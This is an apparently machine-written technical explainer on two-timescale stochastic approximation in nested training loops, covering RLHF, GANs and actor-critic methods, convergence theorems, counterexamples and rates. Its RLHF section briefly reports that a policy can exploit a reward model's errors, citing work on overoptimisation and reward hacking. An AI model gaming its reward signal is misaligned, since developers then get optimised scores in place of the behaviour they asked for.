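# Two-timescale learning dynamics in nested training loops

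## What are nested training loops, and what makes one of them fast?

A nested training loop is a training procedure that runs two learning processes together, each of which changes the other's objective. Many AI systems learn this way. Two-timescale stochastic approximation is the branch of mathematics that describes these loops when one process adapts much faster than the other.

A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. They start with a language model, called the policy, that takes a prompt and writes an answer. People compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single score, and the policy then trains to write answers that score highly. In the iterated version, the developers collect fresh comparisons on the new policy's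 answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this loop at small scale. Each round had 6,000 policy updates and used comparisons on 1,000 instructions, which a larger reward model judged in place of people.

Write φ for the reward model's parameters and θ for the policy's. The reward model R_φ has to predict which of two answers, y₀ or y₁, a judge prefers, and the usual formula for its prediction is

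P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_φ(y₁) − R_φ(y₀))).

Its training error is an average over answers that the policy wrote. If θ changes, the average runs over different answers, and a reward model that was accurate in the last round may be wrong about these. The policy π_θ, for its part, maximises the average over its own answers y to prompts x of

R_φ(x, y) − κ · log[π_θ(y|x) / π_start(y|x)].

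If φ changes, the same answer gets a different reward. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalizes the policy for making an answer more probable than the starting model π_start did, and the constant κ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Further from that text, the reward model's scores become unreliable, and a policy can exploit their errors.

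The same loop appears outside chatbots. *CineEvolve* (2026) describes a video-generation system in which one shared model has two roles, a Director that produces storyboards and a Critic that finds their defects. As the Director improves, its typical mistakes change, and old examples no longer represent them. So after every Director phase, the updated model generates new storyboards, an outside teacher model diagnoses them, and the results refresh the Critic's training pool.

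Freezing the reward model does not always remove the nesting. Many reinforcement-learning methods also train a critic in the technical sense, a network that predicts, from a partly written answer, how much reward the policy will go on to earn. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that a fixed reward model gives the policy a stationary objective, but the critic estimates returns under the current policy, so every policy update changes what the critic has to predict.

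### Small noisy steps

Nearly all of these learners move by gradient steps. A network's parameters are a long list of numbers, and its loss L measures how badly it does. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises with each parameter. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way downhill:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − a · ∇L(θₙ),

where a is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the exact gradient would mean going through all the data at every step, so in practice training uses a small random batch. The result is the true gradient plus a random error.

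The mathematics of such steps is older than neural-network training on any scale. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experiment whose average response rises with some level x in an unknown way. The experimenter wants the level at which the average response equals a given target, but sees only noisy single responses yₙ. Their rule is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ · (target − yₙ).

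One of their applications covers tests in which each trial shows only a response or no response, such as finding the dose of a drug to which half of all subjects respond. A response counts as 1 and a non-response as 0, so with a target of one half, the dose drops by aₙ/2 after a response and rises by aₙ/2 after a non-response. The steps aₙ shrink roughly like 1/n. They must have an infinite sum, or the search could stall before reaching the answer, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the accumulated noise dies away.

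Stochastic approximation is the general name for methods that update a list of numbers in small steps from noisy measurements. Gradient descent on random batches is one example, where the measured quantity is the gradient and its target value is zero.

Neural-network training often keeps the step size constant for long stretches, and a larger step then speeds up learning but leaves more error. *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) illustrates this with a learner that repeatedly moves a fraction a of the way towards a noisy reading of a fixed number. If the noise has variance σ², the average squared error levels off at aσ²/(2 − a), while the part due to a bad starting guess shrinks by the factor (1 − a)² per step. With σ² = 1 and a = 0.1, the leftover error is about 0.053, and the initial error falls a hundredfold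 in about 22 steps. With a = 0.01, the leftover error is only about 0.005, but the same fall takes about 229 steps.

### Step size as a tick of the clock

There is a second way to read these update rules, and the two-timescale theory rests on it. Borkar (2008), in *Stochastic Approximation*, sets the general recursion

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ · [h(xₙ) + noise]

beside the textbook method for solving the differential equation dx/dt = h(x) on a computer, which is to take many small steps xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + a · h(xₙ). Apart from the noise and the changing step size, they are the same. A stochastic approximation scheme is therefore a noisy numerical solution of a differential equation, and the step size is the amount of time that passes per update. Borkar credits Derevitskii and Fradkov (1974) with the approach and Ljung (1977) with extending it and bringing it to engineers. It also gives another reading of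 the requirement that the steps sum to infinity: the updates have to cover all of future time.

If two learners each make 1,000 updates, one with step size 0.01 and the other with step size 0.001, the first runs for 10 units of time and the second for one. The first therefore has ten times as long to settle.

Call the parameters with the larger step size the fast variable, u, and those with the smaller one the slow variable, w. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, study pairs of this type, which in general form are

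uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + α · [f(uₖ, wₖ) + noise]
wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + β · [g(uₖ, wₖ) + noise]

with α larger than β. The timescale ratio is τ = α/β. If w stood still, u would settle (in the well-behaved case) at a point that depends on w. This is the frozen equilibrium, u*(w). In a real run w keeps moving, so u trails behind, and the distance between u and u*(w) is the tracking error. The reduced dynamics are the motion w would follow if the tracking error were always zero. Much of the theory asks when the real pair stays close to this simpler one-learner system.

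A larger learning rate does not guarantee faster learning. The distance a network moves per update is its learning rate times its gradient, and two networks can have gradients of very different sizes. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) adds that the two networks disturb each other by different amounts, so the learning rates alone don't determine how large those disturbances are.

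### Three ways to nest the loops

The most literal form of nesting trains the inner learner all the way to its solution u*(w) for the current w before each outer step, which updates w once. Hong, Wai and colleagues (2020) call this a double loop in *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization*. It makes the tracking error nearly zero, but each outer step requires a whole inner training run. Hong and colleagues also point to settings where it does not fit at all, such as a sequential game in which both sides have to update at the same time.

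A version that uses less compute stops the inner learner after K steps, whether or not it has converged. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a loop of this form, modelled on the training of the Kimi language models, in which both levels are the same network at different points in training. In each outer round, the current policy determines a loss function, the inner loop takes K gradient steps on that loss, and the result becomes the policy for the next round.

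The remaining option is to update u and w together at every iteration and let the two step sizes create the separation. Hong and colleagues call it a single loop. Lee, Kwon and Kwon (2026), in *Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems*, write its differential-equation form for two learners that push the same function f in opposite directions:

dw/dt = −∇_w f(w, u), du/dt = γ · ∇_u f(w, u).

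The speed factor γ plays the same role as τ. Two models can also be trained simultaneously without deliberately separating their timescales. *Cooper* (2025), which trains a policy and its reward model together, generates training data for both within one iteration. The reward model scores the policy's answers. For the reward model's own training, an answer that passes a rule-based check becomes a positive example, and another language model writes a negative one.

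These forms differ only by degree. If the inner learner takes K small steps of size α for each outer step of size β, it advances about Kα units of time while the outer learner advances β. Ten inner steps at equal step sizes therefore have roughly the same effect as τ = 10 in a single loop. As K grows, the scheme approaches the full double loop.

### Common loops

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces synthetic data, such as images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish this data from real data. In adversarial training, an attacker searches for inputs on which a model fails, and the model trains on those inputs.

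A Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily training penalises a policy for exceeding a limit. Suppose a policy should earn reward J while keeping some unwanted quantity C, such as the rate of harmful answers, below a limit d. Training then maximises J − λ(C − d), and a second rule raises the multiplier λ while C is above d and lowers it, but never below zero, while C is below d. The multiplier is a single number, but it is updated in steps, as a network's weights are.

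The last pair involves an agent's harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model. *Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) alternates between editing the harness and fine-tuning the model. A language model reads the failed runs and proposes edits, and the method keeps only the edits that pass a validation test. The model then trains on successful runs under the improved harness.

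| Loop | Objective of the first learner | Objective of the second learner | Usually meant to be fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor (policy) and critic | Earn more reward | Predict the reward that the current actor will earn | Critic |
| Generator and discriminator | Produce data that the discriminator cannot tell from real data | Separate real data from generated data | Discriminator |
| Policy and reward model | Score highly at a small KL penalty | Match human preferences between the policy's answers | No settled choice; between retrainings only the policy moves |
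| Model and attacker | Behave correctly on attacked inputs | Find inputs on which the model fails | Attacker |
| Policy and Lagrange multiplier | Earn reward minus the priced cost | Price the cost so that it meets its limit | Policy in the classical scheme; practice varies |
| Model weights and agent harness | Raise the task reward | Raise the same task reward | Harness, with five rounds of edits per fine-tuning pass in *Co-Harness* |

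In the critic, discriminator and attacker rows, the fast learner supplies the other's training signal. Heusel and colleagues explain that in GANs the discriminator has to learn a new pattern before it can pass it on to the generator. The reward model also supplies a training signal, but it tends to stay fixed while the policy makes thousands of updates, because it depends on human judgements, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes as expensive, noisy and hard to observe. The harness row differs in that both sides raise the same reward and the harness changes by discrete edits, so the differential-equation picture applies to it only as an analogy.

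### Settling, spiralling and blowing up

Suppose the two learners are near a point where neither would move. Let u and w now stand for their distances from that point. Close to it the updates are almost linear, and four numbers describe them:

du/dt = a·u + b·w
dw/dt = c·u + d·w

The numbers a and d give each learner's reaction to its own displacement, and b and c give its reaction to the other's. Together they form a 2-by-2 matrix. Along certain special directions the matrix merely multiplies a displacement by a number λ, called an eigenvalue (no relation to the multiplier above), and a displacement in that direction changes over time as e^(λt). The two eigenvalues are

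λ = (T ± √(T² − 4D)) / 2, with T = a + d and D = ad − bc.

The pair settles if both eigenvalues are negative and blows up if either is positive. If T² is less than 4D, the square root is imaginary and the eigenvalues take the form p ± iq. The pair then circles at a rate q while its distance from the centre changes as e^(pt), so it spirals inwards if p is negative and outwards without limit if p is positive. Actual networks have millions of parameters and as many eigenvalues, but they too settle only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

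For a small case, let the fast learner estimate the slow learner's position, and let the slow learner use the estimate to correct a tendency to drift away from zero:

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + α(wₖ − uₖ)
wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + β(wₖ − 2uₖ)

The frozen equilibrium is u*(w) = w. If u tracked this equilibrium perfectly, w would change by −βw per update and shrink steadily to zero. The matrix has rows (−α, α) and (−2β, β), so its trace is T = β − α and its determinant is D = αβ. We hold β at 0.01 and slow the estimator by lowering α.

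At α = 0.1, so τ = 10, the eigenvalues are about −0.013 and −0.077, and the pair settles without circling. At α = 0.02 they are −0.005 ± 0.013i, and the pair still settles, but in a spiral that takes about 475 updates per turn. At α = 0.01 the real part is zero and the pair moves in a closed loop. At α = 0.005 the eigenvalues are 0.0025 ± 0.0066i, and the distance from the centre doubles about every 280 updates. The estimator has the correct target in all four runs, which differ only in how much it lags behind that target.

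The differential equation only approximates the actual updates. At τ = 1 it predicts a closed circle, but the actual updates drift outwards by about 3% per lap. Each update multiplies a displacement by 1 + λ, and for λ = 0.01i that number has size √(1 + 0.0001), slightly more than one.

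## What does the two-timescale theorem prove, and what must be true first?

In the estimator example, the pair settled when the estimator was fast and blew up when it was slow. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, proved the general result behind this. The scheme is the same pair of recursions as before, except that the step sizes now change from update to update:

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + αₖ · [f(uₖ, wₖ) + noise]
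wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + βₖ · [g(uₖ, wₖ) + noise]

The step sizes have to satisfy

Σ αₖ = Σ βₖ = ∞, Σ (αₖ² + βₖ²) < ∞, βₖ/αₖ → 0.

The conditions on the sums are those of Robbins and Monro, applied to each learner. The theorem adds the condition that the timescale ratio τ = α/β must grow without limit, so no fixed ratio is enough, however large. For example, if αₖ = k^(−0.6) and βₖ = 1/k, then τ is k^0.4, which is about 6 after 100 updates and 100 after 100,000. After a million updates, the fast learner has run for about 626 units of time and the slow one for about 14.

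Under these conditions, and some further ones on f, g and the noise, (uₖ, wₖ) converges with probability one to (u*(w*), w*). Here w* is the point where the reduced dynamics settle, and u*(w*) is the equilibrium of u when w is frozen at w*.

### The proof idea

Start with the fast learner's clock, on which update k takes αₖ units of time. In one such unit, w moves by about βₖ/αₖ times g. That ratio goes to zero, so over any fixed stretch of fast time w comes closer and closer to standing still, and the pair follows

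du/dt = f(u, w), dw/dt = 0.

By assumption, this equation carries u to u*(w) from any starting point. The tracking error uₖ − u*(wₖ) therefore shrinks to zero.

Now switch to the slow clock and rewrite the update of w as

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + βₖ · [g(u*(wₖ), wₖ) + dₖ + noise], with dₖ = g(uₖ, wₖ) − g(u*(wₖ), wₖ).

If g changes by at most L for each unit of change in u, then dₖ is at most L times the tracking error, so it goes to zero as the tracking error does. The total noise from update k onwards also goes to zero, because its variance is at most a constant times the sum of the remaining βⱼ², which shrinks to zero since the full sum is finite. Without these two errors, the updates to w are a numerical solution of the reduced dynamics, dw/dt = g(u*(w), w). So w converges to w*, and since u gets ever closer to u*(w), it converges to u*(w*).

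Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, write the noise-free pair as a single system on the slow clock. Up to their sign convention it is

ε · du/dt = f(u, w), dw/dt = g(u, w), with ε = β/α.

Mathematicians call such a system singularly perturbed. If ε is exactly zero, the first line changes from a differential equation to the condition f(u, w) = 0, which sets u equal to u*(w), so its starting value can't be chosen freely. If ε is small and positive, u first moves quickly from its starting value to near u*(w), then follows u*(w) as w changes.

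Two speeds are not always necessary. Vidyasagar (2026) points out in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* that if the system is already stable with both learners at equal speed, ordinary one-speed stochastic approximation solves the problem. The two-speed scheme is for pairs that are unstable at equal speed but become stable for small enough ε, and his example is actor-critic learning.

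### A pair that needs the separation

The following pair is of this kind:

dw/dt = w − u
du/dt = τ(2w − u)

It is the earlier estimator example in different units, with u now equal to twice the estimate and time measured on the slow clock. With u held at zero, w grows as e^t. With w frozen, the equilibrium of u is u*(w) = 2w, so the reduced dynamics are dw/dt = w − 2w = −w, which are stable.

The matrix has rows (1, −1) and (2τ, −τ). Its trace is 1 − τ and its determinant is −τ + 2τ = τ. The determinant is positive, so the pair is stable exactly when the trace is negative, which means τ > 1.

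| τ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 ± 0.66i | Spirals outwards |
| 1 | ±i | Circles |
| 3 | −1 ± 1.41i | Spirals inwards |
| 10 | −1.30 and −7.70 | Settles without circling |
| 100 | −1.02 and −97.98 | Settles almost exactly as the reduced dynamics do |

As τ grows, one eigenvalue approaches −1, the rate of the reduced dynamics, and the other becomes the rapid decay of the tracking error.

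The same calculation gives the threshold for any linear pair of single numbers. Let du/dt = τ(a·u + b·w) and dw/dt = c·u + d·w, where a is negative, so that the fast learner settles by itself. Its frozen equilibrium is −(b/a)w, so the reduced dynamics have the rate d − bc/a. If that rate is negative, the determinant τ(ad − bc) is positive, and the pair is stable exactly when τ exceeds d/|a|. For positive d, this threshold is the rate at which the slow variable grows by itself, divided by the rate at which the fast one settles by itself when τ = 1. If d is zero or negative, every positive τ meets the condition.

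With many parameters, a, b, c and d become matrices A, B, C and D, and the rate of the reduced dynamics becomes the matrix D − CA⁻¹B, as in *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026). If all eigenvalues of A and of D − CA⁻¹B have negative real parts, the linear pair is stable for every τ above some threshold, which depends on the pair. The ratio of Borkar's step sizes eventually exceeds any threshold, but a run at a fixed ratio below the threshold stays below it.

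### How far the fast learner trails

Suppose each update of the fast learner closes a fraction κ of its tracking error e, and the slow learner's update then shifts the frozen equilibrium by a distance s in the same direction every time. Then

eₖ₊₁ = (1 − κ)eₖ + s.

The tracking error stops changing when the fast learner removes as much error per update as the slow learner adds. At that point κe = s, so the steady error is e = s/κ. With κ = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the steady error is 0.1, which is the distance the target moves in ten updates. An error that starts at zero comes within 1% of that value in about 44 updates. The formula is approximate in real training because neither s nor κ stays constant.

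Both quantities depend on the step sizes. For small steps κ is about αμ, where μ is the strength of the pull towards the frozen equilibrium. The target moves by about s = βm|g| per update, where m is the distance that u*(w) moves for each unit of w. The lag is therefore about

(β/α) · (m/μ) · |g| = m|g| / (μτ).

Halving both learning rates leaves the lag unchanged, because only their ratio matters. In the worked example, m = 2 and μ = 1. At τ = 10, w falls at a speed of 1.30w, so the formula gives a lag of 0.26w, compared with an exact value of 0.30w. At τ = 100, the formula and exact values are both 0.02w. While w falls, u stays a little above 2w, so it pushes w down harder than it would if it equaled 2w. This is why w and u settle at a decay rate of 1.30 instead of 1 when τ = 10.

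For constant step sizes, Lamouri and colleagues bound the mean squared tracking error by a quantity of order α + β²/α², once the effect of the starting point has died away. The second term has the form of the squared lag, and the first is mostly noise that the fast learner picks up by taking large steps. At α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, both terms equal 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Slowing w further would then reduce the lag but not the noise.

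### What goes wrong without each assumption

**Smooth updates.** The functions f and g must be Lipschitz, which means that a change of size δ in the parameters changes each function's value by at most Lδ, for some fixed L. The equation dx/dt = −x³ violates this because the slope of x³ grows without bound. Every solution of the equation goes to zero, but the corresponding update with step size 0.1 takes x = 10 to −90 and then to 72,810. Each overshoot roughly cubes the distance from zero, and step sizes proportional to 1/k do not shrink fast enough to stop this growth.

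**Bounded iterates.** Borkar's theorem assumes that u and w stay bounded. The proof compares the updates with a differential equation over finite time intervals, and the comparison holds only if the parameters stay in a bounded region. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers widely regard boundedness as hard to prove and that much of the two-timescale literature assumes it.

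Borkar and Meyn found a test that can show that a single learner with average update h(x) stays bounded. The test rescales h to h_r(x) = h(rx)/r and takes the limit h_∞ as r grows. This limit keeps only the dominant part of h and describes the learner far from zero. If the equation dx/dt = h_∞(x) is stable at zero, a learner with shrinking steps stays bounded with probability one. For example, h(x) = −x + 5 sin x has the limit −x, so the iterates stay bounded. The test does not determine where they end up, since this h has three equilibria.

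The test also doesn't help when updates grow more slowly than the learner's distance from the origin. Vidyasagar observes that h_∞ is then zero everywhere, so the limiting dynamics don't move the learner back toward the origin. Gradient clipping, the common practice of capping the length of each gradient, produces updates of this type.

**One stable frozen equilibrium for every w.** If there are several, the fast variable can follow one until it disappears and then jump to another. Take

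du/dt = τ(u − u³ + w), dw/dt = −u.

For w between −0.385 and 0.385, u has two stable equilibria, one positive and one negative. While u is on the positive branch, w falls. At w = −0.385 that branch ends, u drops to the negative one, and w starts to rise. At w = 0.385 the negative branch ends, u jumps back to the positive one, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A larger τ makes the jumps more abrupt, but each cycle still takes about 1.6 units of slow time, and the pair does not converge however large the timescale separation is.

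**The frozen equilibrium must vary smoothly.** The theorem also requires u*(w) to be Lipschitz. Suppose an attacker's best attack switches to a completely different kind when the model crosses some threshold. At the switch, the target jumps a finite distance, and the attacker has to start again from a large tracking error. If training keeps the model near that threshold, the error never dies away. Such jumps can't occur under the stronger assumptions of Lamouri and colleagues. There, the pull towards equilibrium has strength at least μ everywhere and f has Lipschitz constant L, so u* moves by at most L/μ per unit of w.

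**Stable reduced dynamics.** The reduced dynamics must not circle or diverge, since even perfect tracking can't help if they do. Borkar's theorem makes the stronger assumption that they have one equilibrium w* that attracts every starting point. Tadić, in *Almost Sure Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation Algorithms*, writes that the reduced dynamics of highly nonlinear algorithms, such as actor-critic methods, almost never have such a point. He instead assumes a function that decreases along the reduced dynamics wherever they are not at rest. A training loss is such a function if the reduced dynamics go down its gradient. He reaches the weaker conclusion that, if the iterates stay bounded, the tracking error vanishes and w approaches the set of all rest points, which can include poor local optima. This form of the theorem is more realistic for neural networks, but two learners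 with opposed objectives may not have the decreasing function it requires.

The **noise** in each update must average to zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance may grow no faster than the squared size of the parameters. A persistent bias b would make the fast learner settle where f + b = 0 instead of where f = 0, and more data would not correct this. Correlated successive samples also violate the zero-mean condition, because the next error is then partly predictable from the last one.

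### Stable at every setting, unstable in motion

In the lag formula, κ is a fixed number. But a fast learner with several parameters has a matrix of settling rates, which may change with w. That change can destabilise the pair even if the frozen equilibrium never moves.

Let u have two components and follow du/dt = A(w)u, where A(w) has the rows

(−1 + 1.5 cos² w, 1 − 1.5 sin w cos w)
(−1 − 1.5 sin w cos w, −1 + 1.5 sin² w).

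The frozen equilibrium is u = 0 for every w. The trace is −0.5 and the determinant 0.5 whatever w is, so the eigenvalues are always −0.25 ± 0.66i. Hold w anywhere and u spirals in to zero. But let w increase steadily, w = t, and one solution is

u(t) = e^(t/2) · (cos t, −sin t),

which grows 23-fold on every turn. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, attributes the textbook counterexample to Markus and Yamabe (1960), in *Global Stability Criteria for Differential Systems*.

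A displacement can grow temporarily, which the eigenvalues don't show. At each setting of w, a displacement grows at rate 0.5 in one direction and shrinks at rate 1 in the direction at right angles to it. If w is fixed, the matrix soon rotates the displacement out of the growing direction and into the shrinking one. If w moves at the right speed, the growing direction rotates with the displacement, which therefore keeps growing.

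The speed is crucial. Let w = ωt, and describe u in coordinates that turn with the matrix. The system then has constant coefficients, with rows (0.5, 1 − ω) and (ω − 1, −1). Its trace is −0.5 and its determinant is (1 − ω)² − 0.5, so it is stable if ω is below about 0.29 and unstable from there up to 1.71. (Above that it is stable again, because the growing direction turns too fast for the displacement to follow.)

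The example does not contradict Borkar, because his step sizes make the speed of w on the fast clock fall to zero, so it eventually drops below any dangerous range. With a fixed ratio, the speed can stay in that range. Hill and Ilchmann (2009), in *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems*, derive stability bounds from the two quantities that matter here, how fast the matrix changes and how fast the frozen systems decay. Baelde also points to adaptive control, where Rohrs and colleagues showed in 1985 that a controller can be stable in every frozen-parameter analysis and still become unstable in use.

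### What newer proofs relax

Vidyasagar proves boundedness where Borkar assumed it. His method combines an energy function for the slow variable with one for the tracking error and shows that the total tends to fall. In the worked example, let e = u − 2w be the tracking error and take

V = w² + e²/2.

Along the noise-free dynamics, dV/dt = −2w² − (τ − 2)e². So V falls whenever τ is above 2, and neither w nor e can grow without limit. The exact threshold was 1, so this kind of argument can require more separation than is necessary.

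Noise increases V in some updates. A theorem of Robbins and Siegmund, from martingale theory, shows that a non-negative quantity converges with probability one if it falls on average, apart from increases with a finite total. The square-summable step sizes keep this total finite. Because the step sizes themselves sum to infinity, V can only converge to zero. This still holds if the noise has a bias that fades fast enough and a variance that grows at a limited rate. Both happen when a learner estimates gradients from the difference between function values at two nearby points, because moving the points closer together reduces the bias but increases the variance.

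Vidyasagar's remark that boundedness does not depend on the condition separating the step sizes is too strong. In the worked example with βₖ = 1/k and αₖ = 1/(2k), the ratio τ stays at 0.5. The frozen and reduced dynamics are both stable and the squared steps have finite sums, yet the parameters grow roughly like k^0.25. Boundedness doesn't require τ to go to infinity, but τ can't stay below the pair's stability threshold, which is 1 here. His convergence result assumes the ratio condition, so the example does not affect it.

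His stability conditions still require the pull on w to grow at least in proportion to its distance from w*, which again excludes a slow learner with clipped gradients.

Mahadevan and colleagues relax the noise assumption. In reinforcement learning, an agent's next situation depends on its current one, so consecutive training samples are related. Their theorem allows noise from a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. They prove that the iterates stay bounded without being artificially confined to a bounded region, and then that the iterates converge.

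Their proof adapts the far-away picture of Borkar and Meyn to two learners. It must keep the fast variable u bounded while the slow variable w may not have settled. Earlier proofs tried to bound the size of u by the current size of w. Mahadevan and colleagues show that it is enough to bound the size of u by a constant times one plus the largest size w has reached so far. They use the result to give the first proof that TDC(λ) converges with probability one. TDC(λ) predicts future rewards from data that a different policy generated. It keeps a running record of earlier states that can grow without limit, so the theorem has to allow unbounded noise.

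The Markov chain in this theorem has one fixed long-run distribution, so the theorem does not cover a language model that trains on its own changing answers. *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise* (Karmakar and Bhatnagar, 2024) lets both learners influence the chain and allows the chain to have several possible long-run distributions. The average update is then a set of possible values, so the paper replaces the differential equation with a differential inclusion, which only requires the direction of motion to lie in that set. This extension requires the noise to stay in a bounded space.

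These proofs remove significant obstacles, most importantly the need to assume boundedness. But to prove convergence to a single point, Vidyasagar and Mahadevan et al. still require one stable equilibrium for each frozen w, stable reduced dynamics and a step-size ratio that tends to its limit.

### Constant step sizes

The classical theorem doesn't cover neural-network training with constant step sizes. The squared steps add up to infinity, so the noise never dies away, and τ stays at the value the developer set. The theorem also doesn't cover a schedule that lowers the learning rates to zero by the end of a run, because its steps have a finite sum and cover only a finite amount of time.

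One can instead prove that the parameters end up near the equilibrium most of the time. Borkar and Meyn show this for a single learner that passes their far-away test and has one globally stable equilibrium. If the constant step a is small, the long-run probability that the parameters are further from the equilibrium than any chosen distance is at most a constant times a. The bound of Lamouri and colleagues plays a similar role for two learners, though they assume that the parameters stay in a bounded region.

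The average position is usually wrong as well. Consider a learner near zero with average update −x + x². For its position to stay the same on average, the mean of x must equal the mean of x², which is positive whenever there is noise. So the learner hovers around a point slightly above its true equilibrium, and averaging over a longer run gives a more precise estimate of the wrong point. For two learners Madhusudanarao and Singh calculate this bias as

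α·b₀ + β·b₁ + (β²/α)·b₂ + smaller terms,

where b₀, b₁ and b₂ depend on the pair and its noise but not on the step sizes. If a second run halves both step sizes, the leading part of the bias halves too. Twice the average of the second run minus the average of the first then cancels it.

The theorem has to assume that the pair has a stationary distribution close to the equilibrium, because local stability does not guarantee one. For example, a learner with average update −x + x² is stable near zero, but beyond x = 1 the average update moves it further away. If the noise has no upper limit, it will eventually carry the learner past that point.

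With constant step sizes, the separation also has an upper limit. In the worked example with β = 0.01, the actual updates are stable only for α between about 0.0101 and 2.02, or τ between 1.01 and 202. The pair diverges below this range because u lags too far behind w, and above it because each fast update overshoots its target by more than the distance it had to cover.

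## How quickly do the two loops converge, and what does separation cost?

Borkar's theorem guarantees that the error goes to zero, but it sets no limit on how long this takes. An error that shrinks like 1/log k would satisfy it, and after a million updates that error would still be about 0.07. A finite-time bound gives a ceiling on the error after every number of updates k, usually in the form

E‖wₖ − w*‖² ≤ C/k^p.

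The left side is the mean-square error, which is the squared distance from the solution averaged over the noise. The constant C depends on the pair, the noise and the starting point, and the exponent p is the rate. Cutting the mean-square error tenfold takes 10 times as many updates at p = 1, about 32 times as many at p = 2/3, and about 46 times as many at p = 0.6.

With noisy measurements, p = 1 is generally the best possible rate, because even the average of k independent readings of a fixed number has a mean-square error of σ²/k. The question for a nested loop is whether the slow learner can still reach 1/k when it depends on a much noisier fast learner.

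### Linear pairs

If both updates are linear, the fast learner's larger error does not hurt the slow learner's convergence rate. Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, analysed step sizes such as βₖ = 1/k for the slow learner and αₖ = k^(−a) for the fast one, with a between 1/2 and 1. They showed that, in the limit of large k, the slow learner's mean-square error is proportional to βₖ and the fast learner's squared tracking error is proportional to αₖ. With a = 0.6, after a million updates βₖ is 10⁻⁶ and αₖ is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the fast learner's squared error is about 250 times the slow learner's, ignoring constants. Kaledin and colleagues (2020) later proved the same rates for finite k.

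There is a simple rule for the slow learner's long-run error: pretend that the fast learner solves its own noisy equation exactly at every update. Let the fast update be a·u + b·w + ξ and the slow one c·u + d·w + ζ, where ξ and ζ are noise. Setting the fast update to zero gives u = −(b·w + ξ)/a, and the slow update becomes

(d − bc/a)·w + ζ − (c/a)·ξ.

The first term is the reduced dynamics. The other two are the slow learner's effective noise, and neither contains the fast step size.

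Polyak–Ruppert averaging is the simplest example. Here u is an ordinary stochastic gradient learner that takes fairly large steps, and w is the running average of its positions:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + (uₖ − wₖ)/(k + 1).

The fast learner would converge without w, but only at the rate k^(−a), while its average converges at 1/k.

Konda and Tsitsiklis showed that, with the best gains, the two-timescale scheme has the same long-run error as one that uses equal step sizes and multiplies the updates by a matrix of gains. Separation therefore does not lower the best achievable error. Its advantage is that only the slow update needs its gains tuned. The choice of step sizes also involves a trade-off early in training, since a large αₖ can make u oscillate, while a large βₖ/αₖ prolongs the time before the errors reach their long-run size.

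### Nonlinear pairs

In *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation: Convergence and Finite-Time Performance*, Doan (2020) proved the first finite-time bound for nonlinear pairs, a weaker rate of k^(−2/3), using βₖ proportional to 1/k and αₖ proportional to k^(−2/3). He assumed that each learner's pull towards its equilibrium grows at least in proportion to its distance from that equilibrium.

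Two terms determine this choice. Noise in the fast steps adds about αₖβₖ to the error bound per update, and the movement of the fast learner's target adds about βₖ³/αₖ². The slow learner removes a fraction of about βₖ of its squared error per update, so the error settles near

αₖ + βₖ²/αₖ².

This combination also appears in the constant-step bound of Lamouri and colleagues. With βₖ = 1/k and αₖ = k^(−a), the two terms are k^(−a) and k^(−(2−2a)), which are equal when a = 2/3. A follow-up, *Finite-Time Convergence Rates of Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation under Markovian Noise* (2021), extended the analysis to correlated samples and obtained the same rate up to a logarithmic factor.

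The second term was an artifact of the proof. Noise in w moves the target u*(w) at random, and Doan bounded these movements as if they all went in the worst direction. Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, used the fact that they largely cancel. He split w into a weighted average of its past noise, whose mean-square size is about βₖ, and a remainder that receives no fresh noise. The target for this remainder moves smoothly, which makes the fast learner easier to analyse. The algorithm is unchanged, and the resulting rate is k^(−a) for any a between 1/2 and 1.

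Chandak says this schedule has the advantage that one can choose it without knowing the system. That is true of the ratio between the step sizes, but his theorem also requires the constant β₀ in βₖ = β₀/k to be large enough, and the threshold depends on how strongly the reduced dynamics contract. If the pull on the slow learner has strength b, its initial error shrinks only like k^(−bβ₀), so with bβ₀ = 0.1, a million updates reduce that error only fourfold.

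Chandak left open whether the slow learner can reach 1/k with a below 1, as it does in the linear case, without further assumptions.

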